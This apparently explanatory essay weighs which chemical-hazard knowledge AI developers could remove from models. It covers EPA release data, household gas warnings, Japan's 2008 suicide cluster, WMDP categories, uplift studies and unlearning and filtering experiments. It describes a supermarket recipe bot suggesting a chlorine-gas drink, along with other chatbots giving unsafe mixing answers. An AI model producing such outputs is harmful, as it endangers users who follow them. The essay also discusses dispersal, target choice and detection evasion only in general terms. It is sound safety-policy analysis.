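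That reply works better for some data than for others. The offsite estimates have been hard to obtain since 1999, so the lack of attacks could mean either that attackers don't want the estimates or that the restriction has worked. The EPA's Toxics Release Inventory provides a fairer test, though with less sensitive data. It has long listed facilities and their chemicals online, and the agency says this has not increased security risks.

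Whether attackers have a substitute for public hazard references depends on who they are. An employee knows the plant better than any database, and a local resident can often see it from the road. Someone comparing plants across the country would have much more work to do without a collection of estimates. The EPA also said in 2019 that consolidated data could "present a more comprehensive picture of the vulnerabilities of a facility" than scattered records. But an estimate of how far gas could travel does not describe a plant's guards or how to cause a release. The second premise is therefore plausible for national collections and rankings, but weak for facts about a single plant whose neighbours already know it is there.

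The third premise requires comparing accidents, which happen regularly, with a type of attack that has hardly ever happened. Earthjustice, which campaigns against the 2026 proposal, used industry reports to count more than 2,800 incidents at facilities in the program since 2004. They killed 113 people, and 20,150 were injured or sought medical treatment. Many such incidents are fires and explosions, so the totals cover more than toxic gas.

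Suppose that accidents kill *D* people a year and that restricting information raises this by a fraction *r*, because neighbours are less prepared and companies feel less pressure to improve. Suppose also that restriction lowers the annual probability of a major attack by *q*, and that such an attack would kill *N* people. Restriction then saves lives on balance if:

q × N > r × D

Earthjustice's total averages about five deaths a year. If restriction raised that by 10%, it would cause an extra half a death a year. To offset that, restriction would have to lower the annual probability of an attack that would kill 1,000 people by 1 in 2,000. That reduction is small, which is why the absence of past attacks does not settle the matter for security officials. But this calculation leaves out injuries and the chance that public pressure could prevent an accident on the scale of Bhopal. If disclosure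 lowered the annual probability of an equally deadly accident by the same amount, that alone would cancel the security gain.

No one has measured *q* or *r*. The best evidence on *r* is indirect. A 2020 review by Carter, Drury and Amlôt, which the EPA cites, found that access to information before an incident helps communities prepare. A 2025 update found improvements in knowledge and intention to act, but these don't show that lives were saved. Schierow noted in 2005 that restricting information might be the cheapest way to reduce the risk of terrorism but would also make plant owners less accountable.

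On this evidence, keeping a national collection of offsite estimates off the internet is a reasonable but unproven precaution. The case for withholding facts about a plant from its neighbours is much weaker, because an attacker gains little from a single record and the neighbours would have to escape a leak.

### What an AI model needs to keep

The dispute has never covered generic hazard information. Even the 2026 proposal, which would remove the data tool's map for security reasons, would publish a safety data sheet online for every regulated substance. An AI developer that removed this information from a model would restrict it more than the EPA did under any of these administrations.

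Much of the harm from removing hazard knowledge from a model would fall on responders. A volunteer firefighter might ask a model what a placard number means, or a nurse might ask what to expect after a patient has breathed phosgene. A model that lacks the relevant fact may give a plausible but wrong answer, and a wrong evacuation distance could be worse than none. Crews should take the distance from the current guidebook in any case, but a model without knowledge of toxicity would be poor at helping them apply it or noticing that someone had looked up the wrong chemical.

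Site-specific data is a much narrower candidate for removal. A developer could exclude compiled lists of chemical plants and their worst-case release distances from the training text without much loss to legitimate users, because fire departments can get current estimates through official channels. But the security gain would probably also be small. The law already restricts the government's public copies to paper, so a model is unlikely to have learned many of them.

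The Justice Department's concern about assembled data also applies to AI agents, since an agent with internet access might use individually harmless records to compare hundreds of sites on request. A developer could let the agent explain the hazards of a plant near the user's home and how to prepare for a leak, but have it refuse to rank the country's plants by how many people they endanger. The 1999 law and its regulations already make roughly this distinction by letting residents read about nearby plants but barring officials from publishing a ranking.

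## Household gas warnings that also work as instructions

People use household cleaning products without the kind of training that waterworks operators get before handling chlorine. Some of these products release toxic gas when mixed, so manufacturers print a warning on the label never to mix cleaning products. The warning prevents accidents, but anyone who wants to cause harm can also learn from it that mixing can be dangerous.

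### One fact with two uses

Suppose that product A and product B release a toxic gas when combined. A warning and an instruction could then read as follows:

- **Warning:** A and B together release a toxic gas, so keep them apart.
- **Instruction:** A and B together release a toxic gas, so combine them.

The warning and the instruction begin with the same words, which state the fact, and differ only in the advice that follows. A reader can ignore the advice, so an editor who deleted the fact from the instruction would have to delete it from the warning too.

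However, the overlap is limited. Someone who wanted to use the gas deliberately might also look for a procedure, such as amounts and a setting, which a warning doesn't need to include. The rule on the label is also less specific than the warning about A and B because it doesn't identify any dangerous pair.

### How often accidents happen

US poison centres give free phone advice at any hour to anyone who has breathed or swallowed something harmful. *Trends in chlorine and chloramine gas exposures* (2024) counted 85,104 reports to these centres involving chlorine or chloramine, a related irritant gas, between 2015 and 2022. About 85% of the exposures happened in the person's own home. Most were unintentional and mild, but 619 people needed critical care and 26 died.

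The yearly total rose from 8,385 in 2015 to 13,503 in 2022. The largest increase, 38.3%, came between 2019 and 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic led people to clean more. *Cleaning and Disinfectant Chemical Exposures and Temporal Associations with COVID-19* (Chang, Schnall and colleagues, 2020) reports 45,550 calls about cleaners and disinfectants in the first three months of 2020, 20.4% more than in the same months of 2019. Calls about inhaled cleaners rose faster, by 35.3%. The timing suggests that advice to disinfect played a part, although call records cannot prove it.

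In one of their cases, a woman heard on the news that she should clean her groceries and mixed products to do it, evidently unaware of the warning against mixing them. She began to wheeze and went to hospital by ambulance, then went home after a few hours.

A poison centre in Florence also received more calls about cleaners and chlorine-type vapours in early 2020, according to *Exposures and suspected intoxications during SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*. The California Poison Control System recorded a 66% jump in household-cleaner exposures in March 2020, then a steady decline, but the US national gas figures were still above their pre-pandemic level in 2022. California's count includes products that people swallowed or spilled on their skin, which may explain the difference.

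The newest national figures, for 2024, cover every kind of exposure to household cleaners. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* gives 87,031 cases among children aged five or under and 74,838 among adults. Cleaners were the most common category for the children. Many of these people will have swallowed a product, so the figures are not comparable with the gas totals.

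Deliberate exposures are much rarer. The three entries for chlorine and chloramine gas in the *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System* by Gummin, Mowry and colleagues (2023) total 11,580 cases involving no other substance. Of these, 11,147 were unintentional and 278 were intentional, a ratio of about 40 to 1. The intentional category includes misuse and suspected self-harm. Another 16 cases were in a separate category that includes malicious acts.

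This ratio probably understates the importance of deliberate harm. A person who dies before anyone calls for help may never enter the poison-centre data. Intentional exposures also tend to be more severe. Across all poisons in 2024, 7.6% of intentional exposures had major or fatal effects, compared with 0.3% of unintentional ones.

### The suicide clusters in Japan

In 2008 Japan had a cluster of suicides involving a toxic gas that people made at home. *Analysis of Japanese Articles about Suicides* (Nabeshima, Onozuka and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 1,000 deaths between January and November, 35 times the number in a comparable period of 2007.

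Instructions appeared on a public website on 11 March 2008, and researchers presumed that online information caused much of the increase. That page alone cannot explain the increase, because Morii and Miyagatani date the rise from January. They also report that some relatives died and that paramedics and carers suffered harm. These people needed hazard information before they entered the room.

Police told internet providers to take the information down, and The Irish Times reported that providers had removed at least 56 references to it. The government restricted sales of products that people could use to make the gas. On 18 April the Japanese Association for Suicide Prevention appealed to the media to report the deaths more carefully. Deaths fell after the sales restrictions and the appeal, but because the measures came so close together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

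Nabeshima and colleagues found that newspaper coverage improved in some ways after the appeal. The share of articles that mentioned a suicide note fell from 23% to about 16%, and fewer articles gave the person's address. But 99% still reported the method, compared with 100% before, so the fall in deaths cannot be due to newspapers leaving out the method. Newspapers may have cut the more dangerous details, but the researchers did not record how fully each article described the method.

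The wider research gives better reasons to withhold such details. Reviews cited by Nabeshima and colleagues found more imitation after heavy coverage and after stories that described the method. Daily figures from Japan in spring 2008 fit this pattern, with attempts rising one to three days after newspaper articles appeared. Front-page articles had about four times the effect of others. This is a correlation, but the order of events and the short delay make it fairly persuasive.

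Other kinds of coverage are associated with fewer suicides, so the World Health Organization's guidelines advise journalists to leave out the method and tell readers where to find help. Only 22% of the articles about the 2008 cluster told readers where to find help, up from 2% in coverage of an earlier Japanese cluster that began in 2003.

None of this research tested warning labels. It supports withholding a method from someone who might imitate it, but it gives little reason to remove a rule against mixing cleaning products, because such a rule does not present mixing as a way to die.

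In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour. Many other countries have similar helplines.

### A recipe bot without a warning

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave released the Savey Meal-bot, which suggested recipes for leftovers when a user entered at least three ingredients. According to TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy*, the bot ran on ChatGPT-3.5.

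Customers soon entered things that weren't food. When the political commentator Liam Hehir entered cleaning products, the bot suggested a drink that would have given off chlorine gas and recommended serving it chilled. Hehir told Newshub (2023) that he had expected "some sort of protection or warning", but added that only "a real idiot" would follow the recipe. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* lists other results, including mosquito-repellent roast potatoes.

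The company's terms required users to be over 18 and did not guarantee that a recipe would be "suitable for consumption". Users also saw a notice that no human reviewed the recipes, Gizmodo reported. Such a notice is a poor substitute for a warning about the gas, because it applies equally to harmless recipes.

Hehir had not asked for a poison, so a safeguard that looked only for requests to make one would not have been triggered. The underlying model had very probably learned from its training text that cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but it failed to apply that fact when writing a recipe. Removing the fact would have made the failure harder to fix, because a model cannot warn about a danger it does not know about.

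Pak'nSave could instead have accepted only ingredients from a list of foods. That would have prevented the recipe without any knowledge of chemistry in the model. A general-purpose assistant can't work this way because people ask it about cleaning as well as cooking.

Similar mistakes have appeared in other products. IFLScience found that Google's AI-written search summaries recommended two cleaning products for the same job. The full answer included instructions to use them one after the other, but no clear warning against combining them. Android Authority reported that Amazon's Alexa listed several cleaners in one sentence that a user could read as a recipe. The OECD's *AI Recipe Generators Pose Health Risks with Dangerous Outputs* (2024), an entry in its AI incident log, describes a dangerous recipe from generators on phones and other devices, but the summary is AI-generated and weak evidence.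 These reports are anecdotes, and people share a chatbot's worst answers far more often than its ordinary ones.

There seems to be no systematic published test of how chatbots handle questions about mixing household chemicals. The closest is *ChEmREF* (2025), a set of emergency-response questions about 1,035 hazardous chemicals. The best models correctly answered 63.9% of multiple-choice questions from hazardous-materials exams. Their recommendations for responding to an incident scored 52.7% when graded by another language model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better. But exam questions draw attention to the hazard, unlike the recipe bot's task.

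*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a case closer to ordinary use, giving a model a picture of two household products and asking it to follow the labels, without saying whether the user meant to combine them. The paper's system, SAFE-PRO, asked whether the user planned to use one product or mix both, and warned that mixing them could be extremely hazardous. When the user replied that they wanted only one, it gave the instructions for that product. This single example does not show how reliably the system would do the same elsewhere, but the question was more useful than a refusal, which would have left the user without a warning.

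### Weighing accidents against deliberate harm

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the two effects of a warning. Suppose a chatbot gives the same warning to a million people, 100 of whom want to cause harm. Without it, 1 in 500 of the others would breathe toxic gas by accident, and the warning halves that risk. Of the 100, two go on to harm themselves or someone else only because of what the warning taught them. Then:

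accidents prevented = 999,900 × 1/500 × 1/2 ≈ 1,000

deliberate harms enabled = 100 × 2/100 = 2

By this count the warning prevents 500 accidents for each deliberate harm it enables. But most accidents are mild. If 0.3% of the accidents and half of the deliberate harms would be serious or fatal, the comparison becomes:

serious accidents prevented ≈ 1,000 × 0.003 = 3

serious deliberate harms enabled = 2 × 0.5 = 1

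The warning still does more good than harm, but by three to one instead of 500 to one. If six of the 100 had learned something decisive from it, the good and the harm would be equal. The large number of accidents therefore does not settle the question, because the result depends heavily on how many people who want to cause harm learn something from the warning that they would not otherwise have known.

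For the general rule on a label, that number is probably close to zero, since anyone can read the label in a shop. Although careful users can read it too, a warning that a chatbot volunteers at the right moment helps someone about to have an accident much more than someone who wants to cause harm. The person who wants to cause harm will look for the information anyway, while the person about to have an accident does not know there is anything to look for.

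### Keeping the warning and omitting the procedure

As a middle course, a model can keep the warning and the first aid but omit any procedure. The first aid is to leave the area, get into fresh air and call a poison centre, or an ambulance if someone has collapsed or is struggling to breathe. The US poison centre number is 1-800-222-1222 (America's Poison Centers, 2026). Ordinary users lose almost nothing when the procedure is left out, because nobody needs to know how to produce a gas to get away from it.

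Deciding whether a model should identify dangerous pairs is harder. A cupboard with 20 products contains 190 possible pairs. A model that answers "never mix cleaning products" for every pair doesn't reveal which are dangerous, but if it judges each pair separately, a patient user could find the dangerous ones by asking about each one.

The uniform answer is enough for most people, and it is right even when the model is unsure of a product's ingredients. It also works after an accident, because the first steps are the same whatever the products were, and the poison centre can ask for their names. But people may dismiss it as excessive caution. When someone seems about to combine two products, a specific warning like SAFE-PRO's is more likely to stop them, even though it confirms that the pair is dangerous. A model could reasonably give the uniform answer by default and keep the specific warning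 for such cases.

The omission would do little to stop a determined person, because safety data sheets list the materials that a product must not touch and old instructions are hard to erase from the internet. It might do more to protect someone in a crisis who asks once and is offered help instead of a method. The Japanese evidence makes this plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the effect for chatbots.

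A model that omits the procedure also has to detect when a question is not about cleaning. If the user mentions wanting to die, repeating the rule on the label is not enough. The guidelines for journalists suggest a better answer, which is to leave out the method and direct the person to help. Anyone else in the home may still need the warning about the gas.

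## Which parts of this knowledge could be removed

The label on a bottle of cleaner warns people about a toxic gas without explaining how to produce it. An AI developer who wanted a model to do the same for chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide would have to sort through far more knowledge and decide which parts are useful only to an attacker.

### Seven layers of knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test of weapons-related knowledge in AI models, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because the writers avoided the most sensitive facts and asked about related ones. The chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 questions and covers explosives as well as chemical weapons. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses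 will score about 25%.

The table below divides knowledge about a toxic industrial chemical into seven layers and pairs each with the closest WMDP-Chem categories. The pairing is approximate. For example, the procurement questions are partly about getting materials outside regulated laboratories, which overlaps with avoiding detection.

| Layer | What it covers | Closest WMDP-Chem categories | Questions |
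|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and toxicity | What the chemical is and how it harms people | General knowledge | 127 |
| Manufacture | How to make it, purify it and check the result | Synthesis, purification, analysis | 118 |
| Storage and handling | How to keep it and move it safely | None | 0 |
| Acquisition | How to obtain it | Sourcing and procurement | 41 |
| Deliberate dispersal | How to expose people to it on purpose | Deployment mechanisms | 65 |
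| Choice of target | Where an attack would do the most harm | None | 0 |
| Avoiding detection | How to escape the notice of police and regulators | Bypass mechanisms | 15 |
| No single layer | Related compounds, likely responses to an attack and other topics | Miscellaneous | 42 |

Li and colleagues based the test on an attacker who obtains ingredients, makes and purifies a weapon, moves it in secret and then uses it. This sequence fits an attack with sarin much better than one with chlorine. Manufacture accounts for 29% of the questions, and someone with a stolen chlorine cylinder would need none of those answers. The test has no category for safe storage or for choosing a target. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour, has six categories of chemical risk, including one for storage but none for choosing a target.

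Dispersal and avoiding detection are the layers most specific to an attack, and together they account for only 80 questions, just under 20% of the test. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how much it knows about them. The models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP-Chem. Suppose the best of them was equally accurate in every category, and its developer then removed everything it knew about dispersal and detection, so that it had to guess on those 80 questions:

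new score = (328 × 0.782 + 80 × 0.25) / 408 ≈ 68%

The developer would have completely removed the most dangerous layers, but the score would have fallen by only ten points. A score close to 25% would mean the model had also lost much of its general knowledge.

### Three tests for each layer

Three questions help show whether a layer of knowledge is worth removing. Do legitimate users, such as plant operators, chemists, physicians and fire crews, need it? Would an attacker, assumed here to be a lone novice, need it and lack it? Could someone recover it anyway, by asking the model to work it out from what remains or by looking it up?

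The answers below are judgements based on the evidence so far. A single answer applies to all three chemicals.

| Layer | Do legitimate users need it? | Would an attacker need it and lack it? | Could someone rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and toxicity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manufacture | Yes | Chlorine: no. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide: partly | Chlorine: yes. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide: partly |
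| Storage and handling | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Acquisition | Chlorine: yes. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide: partly | Chlorine: no. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide: partly | Yes |
| Deliberate dispersal | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Choice of target | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | No | Yes | Partly |

An ideal candidate for removal would be a layer of knowledge for which the answers are no, yes and no. No layer has all three answers, but the layers on avoiding detection and on deliberate dispersal come closest.

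Knowledge of which chemicals are poisonous is the worst candidate for removal. Everyone who works with these chemicals needs it, and an attacker can read it on the container.

The three chemicals differ most in whether an attacker might try to make them. Chlorine is sold ready-made, but an attacker without access to a phosgene or hydrogen cyanide plant might try to make either chemical. Manufacture is a serious obstacle for nerve agents. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) points out that making one takes expertise, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment that most non-state groups don't have. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide fall between chlorine and nerve agents in difficulty. But knowledge of how to make them is also ordinary industrial chemistry, and removing it from a model would take it away from users such as chemists looking for safer ways to make medicines.

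Knowledge of storage and handling is a harder case, because a novice probably does lack it and could be the first person the gas injures. Removing it might hinder some attackers. But it would be perverse to make a model worse at helping people prevent leaks in order to make attackers' leaks more likely.

Where to obtain chlorine is not much of a secret. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, says chlorine was widely available in the Middle East for treating water at the time of the Iraqi bombings. An attacker may still struggle to get any, but the obstacle is then access, which suppliers and police can control better than an AI developer can.

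Knowledge of dispersal is different because past attackers often had the chemical but used it badly. Miotto, in *The potential terrorist use of large language models*, attributes the relatively low casualties in chemical and biological terrorism between the 1980s and the 2000s mainly to the difficulty of weaponising the agents, which took specialised knowledge. Legitimate users need only part of this knowledge. A fire chief has to know how a chlorine cloud moves after a leak, and a hospital planner has to know what an attack might look like, but neither has to know how to carry one out.

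Emergency planners also need to know which places are most exposed to a release, so knowledge about choosing a target has some legitimate use. Ordinary users have almost no legitimate use for knowledge about avoiding detection, and the police and inspectors who study it have their own sources. However, much of it is general criminal knowledge about how investigations work, and a developer who filtered only chemical texts would leave that in the model.

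### How much uplift a model could give

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled chemical attack as a credible concern. Whether removing this knowledge from a model would reduce the risk depends on how much the model helps an attacker.

The largest study to measure this for chemical weapons comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 137 of them worked on chemical plans. One group had an unreleased AI model from the start, another had only ordinary web search, and a third wrote a plan with web search and revised it the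 next day with the model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The chemical plans showed no material increase. Access to the model did not improve their technical quality, but it did improve some operational scores when participants revised an existing plan. The operational scores covered matters such as whether the plotter would be caught.

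The participants were planning with phosgene oxime, a different chemical from phosgene, and had to work out how to produce it. An attacker with a cylinder of chlorine could skip that stage and most of the chemistry a model might help with. Any uplift for chlorine would therefore probably come from operational help, the only area in which Gupta and colleagues saw an improvement. This is discouraging for knowledge removal because a model finds faults in a plan mostly through a general ability to reason about plans, which it would keep even if a developer deleted every text on chemical weapons.

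The study provides no evidence about the choice of target, because the organisers gave each participant a target along with the agent. It also compared a model with web search only for novices, so it does not show how much a model would help someone who already had some training.

Gupta and colleagues also report figures from a database of past incidents. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 led to its use, and 11 of those (about 5%) caused at least 100 casualties. This low share fits the view that dispersal is difficult, although some of the attackers may have wanted to harm only one person.

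The same figures are a reason to be careful with expert ratings. On average, the technical experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the agent and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. Taken literally, these ratings mean that nearly every successful release would harm at least 100 people, whereas only about one in 20 past releases did. The experts probably overestimated how deadly the plans would be in practice. The difference in ratings between the groups is better evidence, since any such bias should affect plans from both.

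### A rule for deciding

A developer can combine these considerations in a simple rule. Removing a layer pays when:

U × (1 − r) × D > C

Here *U* is the uplift from the layer, or the increase in the annual probability of a successful attack, and *r* is the chance that an attacker rebuilds the layer after the developer removes it. *D* is the harm a successful attack would do, and *C* is the value that legitimate users lose each year. *D* and *C* have to be in the same units, such as deaths or money.

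This example uses invented numbers to apply the rule to the dispersal layer. Suppose one novice a year would use a particular model to plan a chlorine attack, and the model's knowledge of dispersal would raise that person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, so *U* is 0.001. Suppose also that a successful attack would kill 100 people, that an attacker would rebuild the missing knowledge 60% of the time, and that the loss to responders and planners would be equivalent to 0.02 lives a year.

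U × (1 − r) × D = 0.001 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.04 lives a year

C = 0.02 lives a year

Removal is worthwhile in this case because it saves twice as many lives as it loses. If the chance of rebuilding were above 80%, it would lose more than it saved. Removing the layer can save at most *U* × *D*, or 0.1 lives a year, even if nobody could ever rebuild it. If the filter were so crude that it also deleted facts about toxicity and first aid, and this lost 0.5 lives a year, removal would do more harm than good however permanent it was.

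None of these quantities is known for chlorine, phosgene or hydrogen cyanide. *C* is the easiest to measure, since a developer could test a model on questions from fire crews and plant operators before and after removing the knowledge. *U* is much harder to measure because attacks are rare and researchers can't let anyone carry out a plan.

*U* also depends on what other companies do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's biological risk as limited because the model adds little to what openly available models can already do. This is a fair way to measure the uplift from one model, but if every developer reasons like this, all the others can use one careless release to justify leaving the knowledge in. Developers acting together would remove much more uplift than any could alone, so the rule favours removal more as an industry standard than as one company's policy.

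### Is there anything left to remove?

An attacker can buy or steal chlorine, and a saboteur finds it already in place, so neither has to know how to make it. Both need to know that the gas is poisonous and roughly how it behaves, but so does everyone who works with it. Removing manufacturing knowledge from a model would not hinder these attackers, and removing the general knowledge would deprive workers of information they need, so there may be nothing worth removing.

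This argument is nearly decisive for sabotage, because the most useful knowledge is about a particular site. It is weaker for an attacker who wants phosgene or hydrogen cyanide but cannot get into a plant, because making the chemical might then be a real obstacle. Even in that case, *C* would be high, because so many industrial chemists use the same knowledge.

One could object that the argument leaves out dispersal and the choice of target. Nobody at a waterworks needs instructions for attacking people with gas or a list of the best targets, so a developer should be able to remove both with little harm to legitimate users.

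The reply is partly right about dispersal. Weapons manuals and instructions written for terrorists are separate documents from safety data sheets, so a filter could delete them entirely with little loss to legitimate users. It could keep histories of Ypres and Syria, because readers can learn what happened there without learning how to repeat it.

A model might work out some of what the developer deleted from what remains. Li and colleagues note that an attacker choosing how to deploy a chemical weapon would draw on its physical properties and its effects on health. For an industrial chemical, both are in the safety data sheet. If one fact follows from two others, removing it for good means removing one of those two as well, and here responders need both. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this is a general limit on unlearning.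 In their example, a model that has unlearned how to make a particular chemical may reconstruct the method from harmless knowledge it has kept.

A working method requires much more than a general idea, though. Textbook facts were not enough for the chlorine bombers in Iraq, and a model starting from the same facts might do no better, so *r* might be fairly low. But a stronger model can infer more from the same facts, so *r* should rise as models improve, and a filter worth using on one generation of models might not be worth using on a later one.

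Removing knowledge of dispersal could also weaken a model's other safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may need some dangerous knowledge to recognise danger. Without knowledge of how people have used chlorine as a weapon, it might not detect that a series of innocent-looking questions added up to an attack. A separate safeguard classifier could keep that knowledge and detect the attack instead, but only if the company runs the model itself.

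The reply works less well for the choice of target. US law already keeps plants' official worst-case estimates off the internet, so developers have little to delete. The rest of the layer consists of facts such as where crowds gather, which no developer could remove from a general-purpose model. An AI agent with internet access could also look up whatever was missing.

This leaves a small amount of text that might be worth removing, mostly detailed instructions for dispersing a toxic gas. The case for removing even that text depends on how much better a tested method is than what a capable model could infer without it, and nobody has measured this for these three chemicals.

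### Why the WMDP authors left chemistry alone

Li and colleagues faced a version of this decision when they published WMDP. They used their unlearning method, RMU, to remove knowledge of biological weapons and hacking, but not of chemical weapons. RMU scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text and tries to leave it unchanged on harmless text. They wrote that WMDP-Chem was useful for measuring risk, but that they were "more uncertain" whether the benefits of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to general capabilities. In terms of the rule, they could not tell whether the left side was larger than *C*.

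They did not explain the decision further, but their results in biology show why it was reasonable. After they applied RMU to Yi-34B, the model's score on a standard virology exam fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Its score across all subjects fell by only two points, even though the model would have been useless to a virology student. The equivalent subjects for WMDP-Chem would be toxicology and industrial chemistry, which far more people need in their daily work.

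Removing knowledge of biology and cybersecurity barely affected what the models knew about chemistry. Yi-34B's score on WMDP-Chem fell only from 58.6% to 55.4%, and a smaller model's score did not change. A developer therefore cannot count on biological filtering to remove knowledge of chemical weapons too.

Unlearning methods like RMU need a collection of dangerous text to work on. Li and colleagues released none for chemistry, so *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left chemistry out of its experiments.

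*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) has since introduced a method that reduced a small model's score on WMDP-Chem from 48.6% to 23.9%, while its score on a broad exam covering 57 subjects fell by less than a point. The chemistry score is suspiciously low. If the model had still answered the 127 general-knowledge questions as well as before and guessed on all the others, it would have scored about 32%. A score of 23.9% suggests that it lost the basic facts about these chemicals along with the dangerous ones, at least in multiple-choice form. Such a loss could easily fail to show up on the broad exam, as nearly happened with virology. The experiment did not include questions from plant operators or physicians, so *C* remains unknown.

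It is also hard to know which text to remove. *SHRED* (2026) compared WMDP's questions on biology and computer security with the texts that researchers use for unlearning, and concluded that many of the answers depend on knowledge that those texts don't contain. Chemistry is unlikely to be easier, because the basic facts are in many textbooks and safety documents.

### The 2023 proposal to censor chemical data

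A year before WMDP appeared, *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) proposed another way to keep dangerous chemistry out of AI. It dealt with models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure, which chemists use to look for new medicines. In an earlier experiment, drug researchers had reversed the goal of such a model so that it looked for toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made the new compounds to test that prediction.

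The simplest precaution is to leave toxic molecules out of the public data that people use to train these models. Campbell and colleagues objected that a good model might still extrapolate to them from the molecules that remained, which is another form of the rebuilding problem. They proposed adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data instead. If *y* is a molecule's true property and *ŷ* is the model's prediction, the aim is:

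average of (ŷ − y)² for sensitive molecules ≫ average of (ŷ − y)² for all others

In other words, the model should be very wrong about dangerous molecules and stay accurate about the rest.

The researchers tested two kinds of error. One gave a molecule the wrong value for the recorded property. The other replaced the molecule with a similar one and kept the original value. Changing the values had little effect on real chemical data. Swapping the molecules worked better, and the researchers could control the strength of the effect by choosing more or less similar replacements. Leaving out the sensitive data, which they had objected to, also worked well but didn't let them control the strength of the effect.

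In their test on real data, the researchers used a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water, and treated high values as a stand-in for danger. They therefore showed that the technique can blur one part of a dataset, but not that it would stop anyone from finding a new poison. They also acknowledged a drawback, which is that chemists rely on accurate toxicity predictions to avoid making something harmful by accident.

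The proposal makes most sense for poisons that nobody has discovered yet, because predictions are the only source of knowledge about them. It would do little for chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, whose toxicity chemists measured long ago. Adding errors to those records would mislead the people who set exposure limits and design gas detectors, and an attacker could still learn that the gases are toxic from the warning labels on their cylinders.

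## What knowledge-removal experiments have shown

Researchers have tested knowledge removal mostly on subjects other than chemistry. They have trained models with little knowledge of viruses, medicine or a particular programming language, then measured what else the models lost and how easily the missing knowledge came back. The main exception is an experiment in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

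### How a filter chooses what to delete

A pretraining filter scores each document in the training text for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, the filter deletes every document that scores above it, and the developer trains a new model on the rest.

Lowering a filter's threshold removes more dangerous documents but also more useful ones. Suppose a filter gives a manual on gas attacks a score of 0.98, a history of Ypres 0.70, a page on first aid for phosgene 0.40 and a guide to cleaning swimming pools 0.05. A threshold of 0.90 deletes only the manual. A threshold of 0.60 also deletes the history, and a threshold of 0.30 deletes the first-aid page as well.

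*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of producing the scores that were tried at Anthropic. The method that needed the least computation counted how often a document used names from a list of dangerous terms. Others used a small language model trained on labelled examples, or a large one that scored each document against written rules. Another compared an ordinary language model with one specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one did, the document was probably harmful.

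The large model with written rules did best in tests, but running it on the entire training text would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model.

### Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered text and the other from filtered text with the same number of documents. They then tested both models on questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%.

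The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. The difference is only 2.9 percentage points, but Anthropic described it as a 33% reduction because it counted only the part of each score above guessing:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

This is a fair way to calculate the reduction, since no filter can stop a model from guessing. But the result is sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

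The unfiltered model also had little relevant knowledge to begin with. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By that formula, the filter reduced *k* from about 12% to 8%. Stronger models have far more of this knowledge. Four openly available models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 64.6% and 76.5% on the chemistry part of WMDP. These scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic gave no separate figure for chemistry. Still, reducing *k* by one third in the best of those models would leave it with a score of about 59%.

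Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose at the filtering threshold they chose. When they filtered more aggressively, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect if weapons documents share much of their vocabulary with textbooks. This suggests that information about chlorine weapons would be hard to filter out without similar losses, because even chlorine hazard warnings use the same vocabulary.

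When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check on the small one, the filtered model's weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones in their classifier tests. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its test score alone.

### Why an accurate filter can delete mostly ordinary text

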